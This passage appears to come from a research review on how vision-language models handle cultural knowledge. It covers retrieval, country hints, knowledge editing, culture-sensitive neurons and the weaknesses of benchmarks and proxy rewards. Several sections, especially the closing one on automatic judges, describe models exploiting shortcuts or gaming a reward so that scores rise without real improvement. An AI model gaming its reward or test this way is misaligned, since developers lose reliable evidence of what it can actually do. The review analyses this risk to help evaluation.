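The summary made every open model worse, and an example picture helped only the first three in the table. People could use the same information. Nikandrou and colleagues' participants mostly didn't know the concepts, but they scored 73.1 with the summary, 74.5 with the picture and 80.9 with both. They answered a smaller set of questions, half with the correct answer "yes" and half "no", so their scores aren't directly comparable with the models', but the scores show that the descriptions were good enough to use.

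Models answered "yes" more often when the prompt included the summary. On an easier version, where the question might be about an animal and the picture might show a drink, most models improved or barely declined. They could use a summary to reject something completely different, but not to tell two similar things apart.

CROPE and RAVENEA require different skills, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the gains in RAVENEA. In RAVENEA, the article is usually about something related to the picture, and a model can often pick whichever option the article mentions. In CROPE, the summary describes the thing in the question, but in 64.7% of cases the picture shows something else, so the model has to compare the text with the image. The gains in RAVENEA may come more from reading the article than from understanding the picture better.

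The open models in this experiment date from 2024 and have at most 11 billion parameters, so current models may be better at using descriptions. Current models may also need descriptions less, since GPT-4o already scored 88.9 with nothing added.

### Naming the country in the prompt

A much simpler aid is to name the country. *GIMMICK* (Schneider, Holtermann and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect with questions about 728 traditions from UNESCO's intangible heritage lists, such as a Japanese method of making silk. Each question came with a picture and no answer options. Naming the tradition's country raised accuracy by about half in most regions and nearly doubled it for sub-Saharan Africa in some large models. Naming only the wider region had little effect and sometimes lowered accuracy.

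These are relative gains on very low scores. The largest open models averaged 9.3% on sub-Saharan Africa without a hint, so even if that score doubled, they would get more than four out of five answers wrong.

*CVQA* found that naming the location had almost no effect on older models answering four-option questions. It raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on the English questions from 48.3% to 49.6% and lowered CLIP's from 43.8% to 42.7%. The question format probably explains part of the difference. When a model has to come up with a name itself, knowing the country rules out most candidates, but it may not rule out any of four options that all come from the same place.

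In both tests, the hint gives the origin of the pictured thing. If a Norwegian tourist photographs an unfamiliar dish in Addis Ababa, the model needs the information that the dish is Ethiopian, and the tourist's nationality doesn't help identify it. If someone asks how a hand gesture will come across, the model needs the audience's country. Adding only the user's country to every prompt would help with some questions and mislead the model on others.

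### Correcting a model one concept at a time

Knowledge editing makes a small change to a trained model so that it answers a particular question correctly. *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models*, by four of the five researchers behind CROPE, applied it to cultural concepts that models had failed to recognise, such as the *nadaswaram*, a South Indian wind instrument. Each model had roughly 800 to 870 such failures.

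The researchers compared several methods. Fine-tuning changed the last layer of the language model. MEND uses a second network to predict the right change to the weights. WISE keeps an edited copy of part of the model and decides for each input whether to use the copy or the original. GRACE stores corrections and applies them only when the model's internal activity closely matches a stored case. IKE changes no weights and puts worked examples in the prompt. These are the results for single edits to Qwen3-VL 8B:

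| Method | Names the concept in the edited picture | Names it in a new picture | Preserves answers about unrelated pictures | Answers factual questions about the pictured concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 100.0% | 70.3% | 84.4% | 15.6% |
| MEND | 93.1% | 85.9% | 80.8% | 13.8% |
| WISE | 100.0% | 96.1% | 57.4% | 14.2% |
| GRACE | 100.0% | 6.4% | 99.2% | 17.0% |
| IKE | 96.8% | 96.4% | 29.9% | 23.2% |

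All five methods corrected the original mistake, but none did well on everything else. GRACE left other answers alone because its corrections hardly ever applied to a new picture. IKE's worked examples carried over to new pictures but badly disrupted unrelated answers, even though the model's weights hadn't changed.

The last column shows that the edits barely spread to related knowledge. After learning to name the nadaswaram, a model should be better able to say where people play it at weddings. In a sample of such questions, editing corrected 35 of Qwen3-VL 8B's answers, made 21 correct answers wrong and left 366 unchanged. Some of these failures come from gaps in the model's knowledge rather than from the editing methods. Across the whole dataset, the model answered only 39.3% of factual questions correctly even when the question named the concept, so it often had no fact to connect with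 the new name.

Repeated edits caused more damage. Average performance had dropped sharply by the fiftieth edit, and the fine-tuned models forgot early edits faster than recent ones. Fifty concepts wouldn't cover one country's dishes, and CultureVerse contains 19,682 concepts. Editing could fix an embarrassing mistake, but it can't yet teach a model about a culture it doesn't know.

### Where is cultural knowledge inside a model?

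Targeted changes would be easier if developers knew which parts of a model handle which culture. Zhao, Choenni and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Culture-Sensitive Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, looked for individual neurons that respond to particular cultures. They used CVQA's questions in English, so that they wouldn't simply find neurons for different languages, and divided them into 25 cultural groups:

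1. They recorded how often each neuron fired on half of the questions, counting only those the model answered correctly.
2. They scored each neuron by the gap between the culture for which it fired most often and the runner-up.
3. They switched off the highest-scoring 1% of neurons for one culture at a time and tested the model on the other half of the questions.

If a neuron fires on 30% of tokens for India and 12% for Indonesia, the culture with the next-highest rate, its score for India is 0.18. A neuron that fires on 80% of tokens for every culture scores zero. Subtracting matters because selecting neurons by firing rate alone picked out general-purpose ones, and removing those affected all cultures about equally.

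The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after Zhao and colleagues switched off the neurons:

| Model | Questions about the same culture | Questions about other cultures |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | −5.52 | −0.64 |
| Pangea-7B | −4.33 | −0.72 |
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | −1.39 | −0.63 |

Switching off random neurons in Qwen lowered its score by only 0.19 points, so the chosen neurons do have some connection with their culture. But Qwen typically gets about 60% of these questions right, so it kept most of its ability when the chosen neurons were switched off. That remaining ability may depend on many neurons that several cultures share, or on the vision encoder, which the researchers didn't examine. The chosen neurons may also respond to something that merely appears alongside a culture in CVQA, such as place names or a type of landscape.

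Finding these neurons doesn't add knowledge to the model. Zhao and colleagues suggest that developers could train only the relevant parts of a model or amplify their activity. Han and colleagues ran the closest test of amplification so far, a text-only experiment that reproduced inside the model the change caused by naming a country. This helped only slightly.

### What the model still has to learn in training

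Retrieval can replace some training for small models, which store less knowledge. They still have to identify what a picture shows, or the search won't find the right article. In the editing study, adding a picture to factual questions that named the concept left Qwen3-VL 8B's accuracy almost unchanged, at 39.7%. Accuracy fell to 24.3% when the question said only "this wind instrument" and the model had to identify it from the picture.

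A search based on the model's own description has the same weakness. Across the whole M4-RAG test, searching with a caption of the image gave worse results than no retrieval. In one example, the picture shows *chitranna*, an Indian lemon rice, and the models identify it as "yellow rice" or "biryani". Searching with the image itself found an entry for lemon rice, which led to the right answer. Image search doesn't require the model to name the dish first, but it needs an encoder that has learned what such dishes look like, so diverse training images are still necessary.

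The model also has to understand the text it is given. When Anugraha and colleagues gave models helpful background in the local language instead of English, accuracy in languages with little training data fell by as much as 32.4 points for Qwen2.5-VL 32B and 28.8 for Pangea. The best description of a Javanese ritual may well be in Javanese, and these models would struggle to use it.

Norms are harder still, because the user may not mention what needs looking up. None of these experiments tests whether retrieval leads a model to give a warning the user didn't ask for. If the guest in Japan uploads a photo of the koi plate and asks about wrapping paper, an ordinary search will probably return articles about wrapping paper or carp. A developer could make the program search for gift taboos whenever a picture shows a present, but the model would still have to detect that there are four fish.

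## Can cultural competence be measured well enough to train on?

Developers judge all these methods by test scores, and a cultural reward also trains the model to raise a score. The model then gets better at whatever the score measures, which may be only part of cultural competence. Manea and Libovický consider cultural competence much harder to evaluate than language neutrality, because no single test can suit every culture.

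### What a quiz about a rice cake leaves out

Yadav and colleagues make the broadest criticism of existing tests in a position paper that draws on cultural studies, visual studies and semiotics (the study of signs). They looked at 35 recent papers on images and culture and found that many are not grounded in theories of how images carry meaning. For example, CVQA's categories are slightly modified from those of a general test of questions about images.

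They propose five frameworks for studying what a picture means in a culture. The table applies these to a CVQA picture of a Filipino rice cake. The questions about material culture and symbolism are based on theirs, and the other three extend the idea.

| Framework | What it examines | A question about the rice cake |
|---|---|---|
| Processual grounding | Who defines the cultural meaning | Would Filipinos choose this picture to show what the cake means to them? |
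| Material culture | How people make, use and share an object | Do people usually make it at home, buy it at a stall or buy it factory-made? |
| Symbolic encoding | What a picture suggests beyond what it shows | Does the cake have religious significance? |
| Contextual interpretation | How a viewer's background shapes the reading | Do a teenager in Manila and an emigrant in Dubai see the same thing in it? |
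| Temporality | How meanings change | Did people eat it on the same occasions fifty years ago? |

CVQA's questions cover the cake's name and when people in the Philippines usually sell it. A model could answer both correctly without knowing who makes the cake or what it means to anyone.

Much of this gap comes from the choice of questions, not from the multiple-choice format. The question "Homemade, from a stall or from a factory?" would work with fixed options. The format causes more trouble when viewers disagree, because it allows only one correct answer. A test could instead record how many people in each group choose each answer and compare the model's answers with that distribution, but this would take many annotators per question.

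Yadav and colleagues ran no experiments, so they don't show how much the gap matters. A model that can name the cake may usually also know who bakes it. They give a white dove as an example of a symbol and say that people universally read it as a sign of peace, which shows how easily test designers can treat one reading as the only one.

### Does an answer survive rewording?

Even on the questions that tests do include, a right answer may depend on the wording. Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *BLEnD-Vis*, checked this with facts about everyday life in 16 regions, which they took from the text-only test BLEnD. They wrote each question in three ways:

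- The original version names a region, and the model picks the food, sport or other item that belongs to it.
- The reversed version names the item, and the model picks the region.
- The picture version replaces the item's name with a generated image and a phrase like "this food", and the model again picks the region.

Each version has 21,782 questions with four options. Averaged over twelve models, accuracy was 54.0% on the original version and 52.0% on the reversed one, which looks like a minor difference. The results for individual regions show much larger changes in both directions:

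| Region | Original | Reversed | Picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 64.9% | 77.4% | 80.9% |
| China | 61.9% | 67.8% | 82.2% |
| Ethiopia | 43.8% | 37.5% | 64.7% |
| Algeria | 50.7% | 36.8% | 53.3% |
| North Korea | 49.5% | 35.5% | 55.5% |

Tan and colleagues suggest that when a model can't identify where something comes from, it defaults to well-known countries. This raises its score when the answer is the United States and lowers it when the answer is Algeria. The gap between the two countries is 14 points with the original wording and 41 with the reversed wording, so a developer could make a model look fair or unfair by choosing the direction of the question.

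They also report that models rarely get a fact right in both words and pictures. On average, the models answered both the reversed question and its picture version correctly only 42.2% of the time. But this figure can't exceed the lower of the two scores, and the reversed questions were hard. GPT-4o got 63.4% of the reversed questions right, 92.0% of the picture questions, and 60.8% of the pairs. So when it got the reversed question right, it nearly always got the picture version right too. DeepSeek-VL2-small, a much weaker model, got about half of each version right and 24.9% of the pairs, which is close to what we would expect if its answers to the two versions were unrelated.

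A training experiment on the same test shows more clearly the risk of using such scores as a target. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned four models on the reversed questions, without any images, then tested them on pictures, using question templates left out of the training. PaliGemma 2's accuracy rose from 52.7% to 92.6%. Text about other questions is unlikely to have taught it to recognise so many more pictures, so it probably learned how to handle this kind of question. A developer who saw only the score would conclude that the model's cultural knowledge had greatly improved.

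### Two cultures in one picture

Most tests show one culture at a time, but people eat ramen in Paris and put dishes from several countries on one table. In *World in a Frame*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2025) built a test of such scenes called CultureMix. They started with pictures of 247 foods from 30 countries on a plain white background, then used image-editing models to add a second dish beside the food, a street or landmark behind it, or both. The model must name the food and the country most associated with it.

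Placing a foreign dish beside the food did little harm, but foreign backgrounds lowered accuracy at identifying the food's country by up to 14 points. Across ten models, adding a dish or background from another country shifted about 15% of answers to that country and another 12% to a different country on the same continent. A background from the food's own country helped. The models were evidently using the background to guess where the food came from, which works in a test where every scene comes from a single culture.

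Kim and colleagues repeated the experiment with neutral objects, such as scissors and a teddy bear, to check whether clutter alone was the cause. These objects generally lowered accuracy less than items from a different culture did. Accuracy also fell in a small set of 100 real photographs when the two dishes came from different cultures.

They tried three remedies on two open models: telling the model to concentrate on the food, having it reason step by step, and fine-tuning it on about 5,000 mixed images. These are the accuracies on foods left out of the training:

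| Remedy | Ovis2.5-9B, food alone | Ovis2.5-9B, with background | InternVL3-8B, food alone | InternVL3-8B, with background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 5.7% | 11.1% | 2.1% |
| Instruction to focus | 16.7% | 6.0% | 9.7% | 2.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 15.3% | 6.6% | 9.7% | 2.7% |
| Fine-tuning | 15.3% | 8.6% | 9.7% | 4.2% |

Only fine-tuning brought statistically significant gains. Step-by-step reasoning also made the model's answers about the same food less consistent, often because it reasoned from the background.

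Fine-tuning hardly changed the scores for food alone, so it seems to have taught the models to ignore scenery rather than to recognise more dishes. Ignoring scenery is useful, but the experiment may overstate how well the models learned to do it, because Kim and colleagues divided the images by food and the same 50 backgrounds could appear in both training and testing. Accuracy also remains very low.

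### Keeping the type and losing the object

A measure can also reward a model for making things more typical than they are. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Polytropos*, looked for this in descriptions of 374 museum objects from the Metropolitan Museum of Art and the Getty:

1. Five vision-language models described each object.
2. An image generator drew a picture from each description, without seeing the object.
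3. GPT-4.1-mini looked at the new picture and named the culture it came from.
4. Another model compared this answer with the museum's record.

GPT-4.1-mini named the right culture for 52.1% of the original photographs and for 54.6% to 59.1% of the pictures drawn from descriptions, though the difference was statistically clear for only two of the five models. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the descriptions keep what is typical of a culture but lose details of the particular object. One description turned a figure seen from behind into one facing the viewer, and another changed yellow to "gold".

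Museum curators had written descriptions of 230 of the objects. Their descriptions made 10.9% of these objects newly recognisable, compared with 10.9% to 15.2% for the models' descriptions. The models drifted towards the typical somewhat more than the curators did, but not by much.

The evidence that the particular object disappears is weak, because GPT-4.1-mini rarely recognised the object even in the original photographs. It claimed to identify the exact object in only 2.67% of the originals, or ten photographs, and the museum catalogue confirmed three of those answers. With so few originals recognised, the lower rate of 0.49% for the new pictures shows little about what they have lost.

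This is still a risk for training. If a developer rewarded descriptions whenever a recogniser could name the culture, a description that presented an unusual Chinese vase as a standard one would score higher than an accurate one. The reward would also reproduce the recogniser's errors. The recogniser correctly placed only 25.0% of the photographs of objects from the Americas and often mistook American works for European ones.

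### What a country label rewards

Many tests use the name of a country as the right answer. Suppose a developer rewards a model for recognising photographs from Japan, and 80% of the training photographs show someone in a kimono because the collectors searched for typical scenes. One version of the model uses signs, roads and buildings, and gets 70% right whatever people are wearing. Another has learned only that a kimono means Japan, and scores 80% by getting every photograph with a kimono right and every other one wrong.

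| | Training photographs, 80% with a kimono | Ordinary streets, 2% with a kimono |
|---|---|---|
| Model that reads the scene | 70% | 70% |
| Model that looks for a kimono | 80% | 2% |

The second model gets the higher reward, although it fails on nearly every photograph of an ordinary Japanese street. It would also mistake a photograph of a kimono at a São Paulo festival for one taken in Japan. Its shortcut scores $q$, the share of training photographs that contain a kimono, so it outscores the first model whenever $q$ is above 0.7.

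Models already take such shortcuts without any special reward. For *GeoBiaset*, Niccoli, Dani and colleagues (2026) used an image-editing model to insert a person into each of 329 photographs with known locations, varying the person's apparent race, gender and clothing. GeoCLIP, an encoder that matches images with coordinates, placed 81.9% of the original scenes within 2,500 km of their true location, but only 55.3% of the edited ones.

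Covering the inserted person in the edited photographs, and the same area in the originals, showed what caused the 26.6-point loss. Hiding part of the scene accounted for about 8.5 points, accidental changes to the background for 0.7, faces for roughly 8.4, and clothing, skin and other features of the person for 9.0.

Stereotyped clothing lowered GeoCLIP's accuracy by another 15.5 points for Black people and 10.6 for East Asian people, but made almost no difference for Middle Eastern people. General vision-language models were less sensitive, but 16% to 24% of their guesses still moved into the region the researchers associated with the person's race. Some of those moves would happen by chance, since any person in the foreground hides part of the view.

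Models also make mistakes about ordinary street scenes with no person in the foreground. In *VLMs as GeoGuessr Masters*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025) asked four models to locate 1,200 Google Street View images. The models often placed modern city streets from developing countries in rich countries, and suburban or rural views in developing ones. They also guessed countries' best-known cities too often. Lagos made up 10% of the Nigerian images but 43.7% of GPT-4o's answers for them. These models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

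The same kind of shortcut can be dangerous outside geography. Yu and colleagues found that models often mistook pictures of emergencies involving fire for celebrations.

Models make similar associations with faces. *Cultural Awareness in Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested four models on portraits paired with the names of countries and reports, for example, that one model favoured Iran for Middle Eastern faces and Venezuela for Latino ones. A face doesn't show which country someone is from, so every choice in this test relies on a stereotype of some sort, but a model without strong associations would spread its choices more evenly.

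A more precise label only partly solves the problem. *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens* (2025) criticises BLEnD and other tests for using national groups that hide ethnic, linguistic and religious differences. The criticism is slightly unfair to BLEnD, which includes regions such as Assam, West Java and northern Nigeria, but most of its groups are whole countries. Language is a more common label but no more reliable. Of the papers covered by *CultureMINE* (2026), a survey of work on language systems, 72.8% used language as the main stand-in for culture and 22.2% used geography.

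### Stereotypes in stories, and a score that missed them

Stereotypes also appear when models write freely. Mukherjee and Ghosh (2025), in *Toward Socially Aware Vision-Language Models*, gave five open models a picture and asked for a story for a child of a given nationality. They collected 73,500 stories for 42 countries. Gemma 3 12B's most distinctive words included "pharaoh", "pyramids" and "Nile" for Egypt, and "maple", "hockey", "moose" and "syrup" for Canada. The characters' names mostly came from each country's ethnic majority.

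The method exaggerates the effect somewhat because it selects words that set one country's stories apart from the rest. An Egyptian story about homework and football would add little to such a list. People rated a sample of the stories 6.2 to 7.9 out of 10 for avoiding stereotypes, but 3.4 to 6.3 for cultural authenticity.

The scores for these stories show that an automatic reward could favor the stories that people rate lowest. Mukherjee and Ghosh used CLIPScore, which uses CLIP to measure how well a text fits a picture. SmolVLM2, the smallest model, did best by this measure. CLIP matched its stories with the right pictures for the same nationality 28.7% of the time, compared with 22.2% for Gemma 3 12B. But the raters gave SmolVLM2 the lowest average score, 4.05 out of 10, and Gemma 3 12B the highest, 6.81.

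SmolVLM2 also wrote the shortest stories, which may have raised its CLIPScore, since CLIP's text encoder can take in only 77 tokens. The human ratings are limited too, with two annotators, a language model as an additional rater, and 50 stories per model. Even so, the gap between the two models is large, and training on CLIPScore would have pushed Gemma towards SmolVLM2's style.

### When an imperfect measure still helps

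Cultural tests can still be useful despite these problems. *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (2026) describes proxies such as language and value surveys as giving a partial view of culture, which seems right. In the kimono example, the developer could keep the country label and collect more varied photographs. If half of them showed kimonos, the shortcut would score 50%, below the 70% scored by the model that reads the scene.

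Zhang and colleagues provide some evidence that a good but imperfect measure can guide training, although only for text. They trained the same language model with each of 17 reward models. The reward models' accuracy on their cultural test accounted for more than 60% of the variation in how well the trained models later did on other cultural tests. Accuracy on a translated general-purpose test accounted for less than 10%. GPT-4o graded many of the final answers, so part of the correlation may reflect its preferences.

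They also devised a quick check to run before training. They changed an answer's cultural content while keeping its cultural label, then kept the content while removing the label, changing the language or rewording the answer. Only the best reward models gave scores that depended mainly on the content. A developer could do the same with pictures by swapping the background or the clothes and checking that the reward doesn't change when those details are irrelevant.

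A cultural measure is much safer to train on if it covers varied situations, if members of the culture have checked it, and if the test shares as little as possible with the training data. Existing tests meet these conditions to different degrees:

| Test | Variety | Checked by members of the culture | Separate from training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| NormViz | Norms in 16 countries, mostly generated pictures | Yes | Yes, in its developers' own experiments |
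| CVQA | Ten subjects, 39 country-language pairs | Yes, native speakers helped write it | Only if developers avoid its public questions |
| MaRVL | Five languages, true-or-false statements | Yes | Uncertain, as it has been public since 2021 |
| BLEnD-Vis | Everyday life in 16 regions, no norms or values | Partly, as the annotators didn't always know the region | Yes, by question template |
| CultureMix | Food only, but with mixed scenes | Not necessarily | By food, but not by background |
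| CultureVerse | 188 countries and regions, 15 categories | Not for most countries | No, the same concepts appear in both |

NormViz comes closest to meeting all three, and Yerukola and colleagues' paired pictures also reveal when a model always gives the same answer. CVQA is a good choice for testing factual knowledge if the developer trains on something else. Qiu and colleagues, for example, trained on its questions, so it isn't an independent test of their models.

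These tests can support training for recognition and for judging a norm when the question calls for it. None of the six covers advice that a user didn't know to ask for. CROSS does, but it uses GPT-4o as the judge and has no harmless questions.

For this kind of advice, a developer who has only an automatic judge should keep a second test out of training, with questions about both harmless and offensive gifts, and have people from each country grade the answers. If the reward keeps rising while those grades stay flat or fall, the model is learning to score well with the judge without giving better advice, and the developer should stop training.
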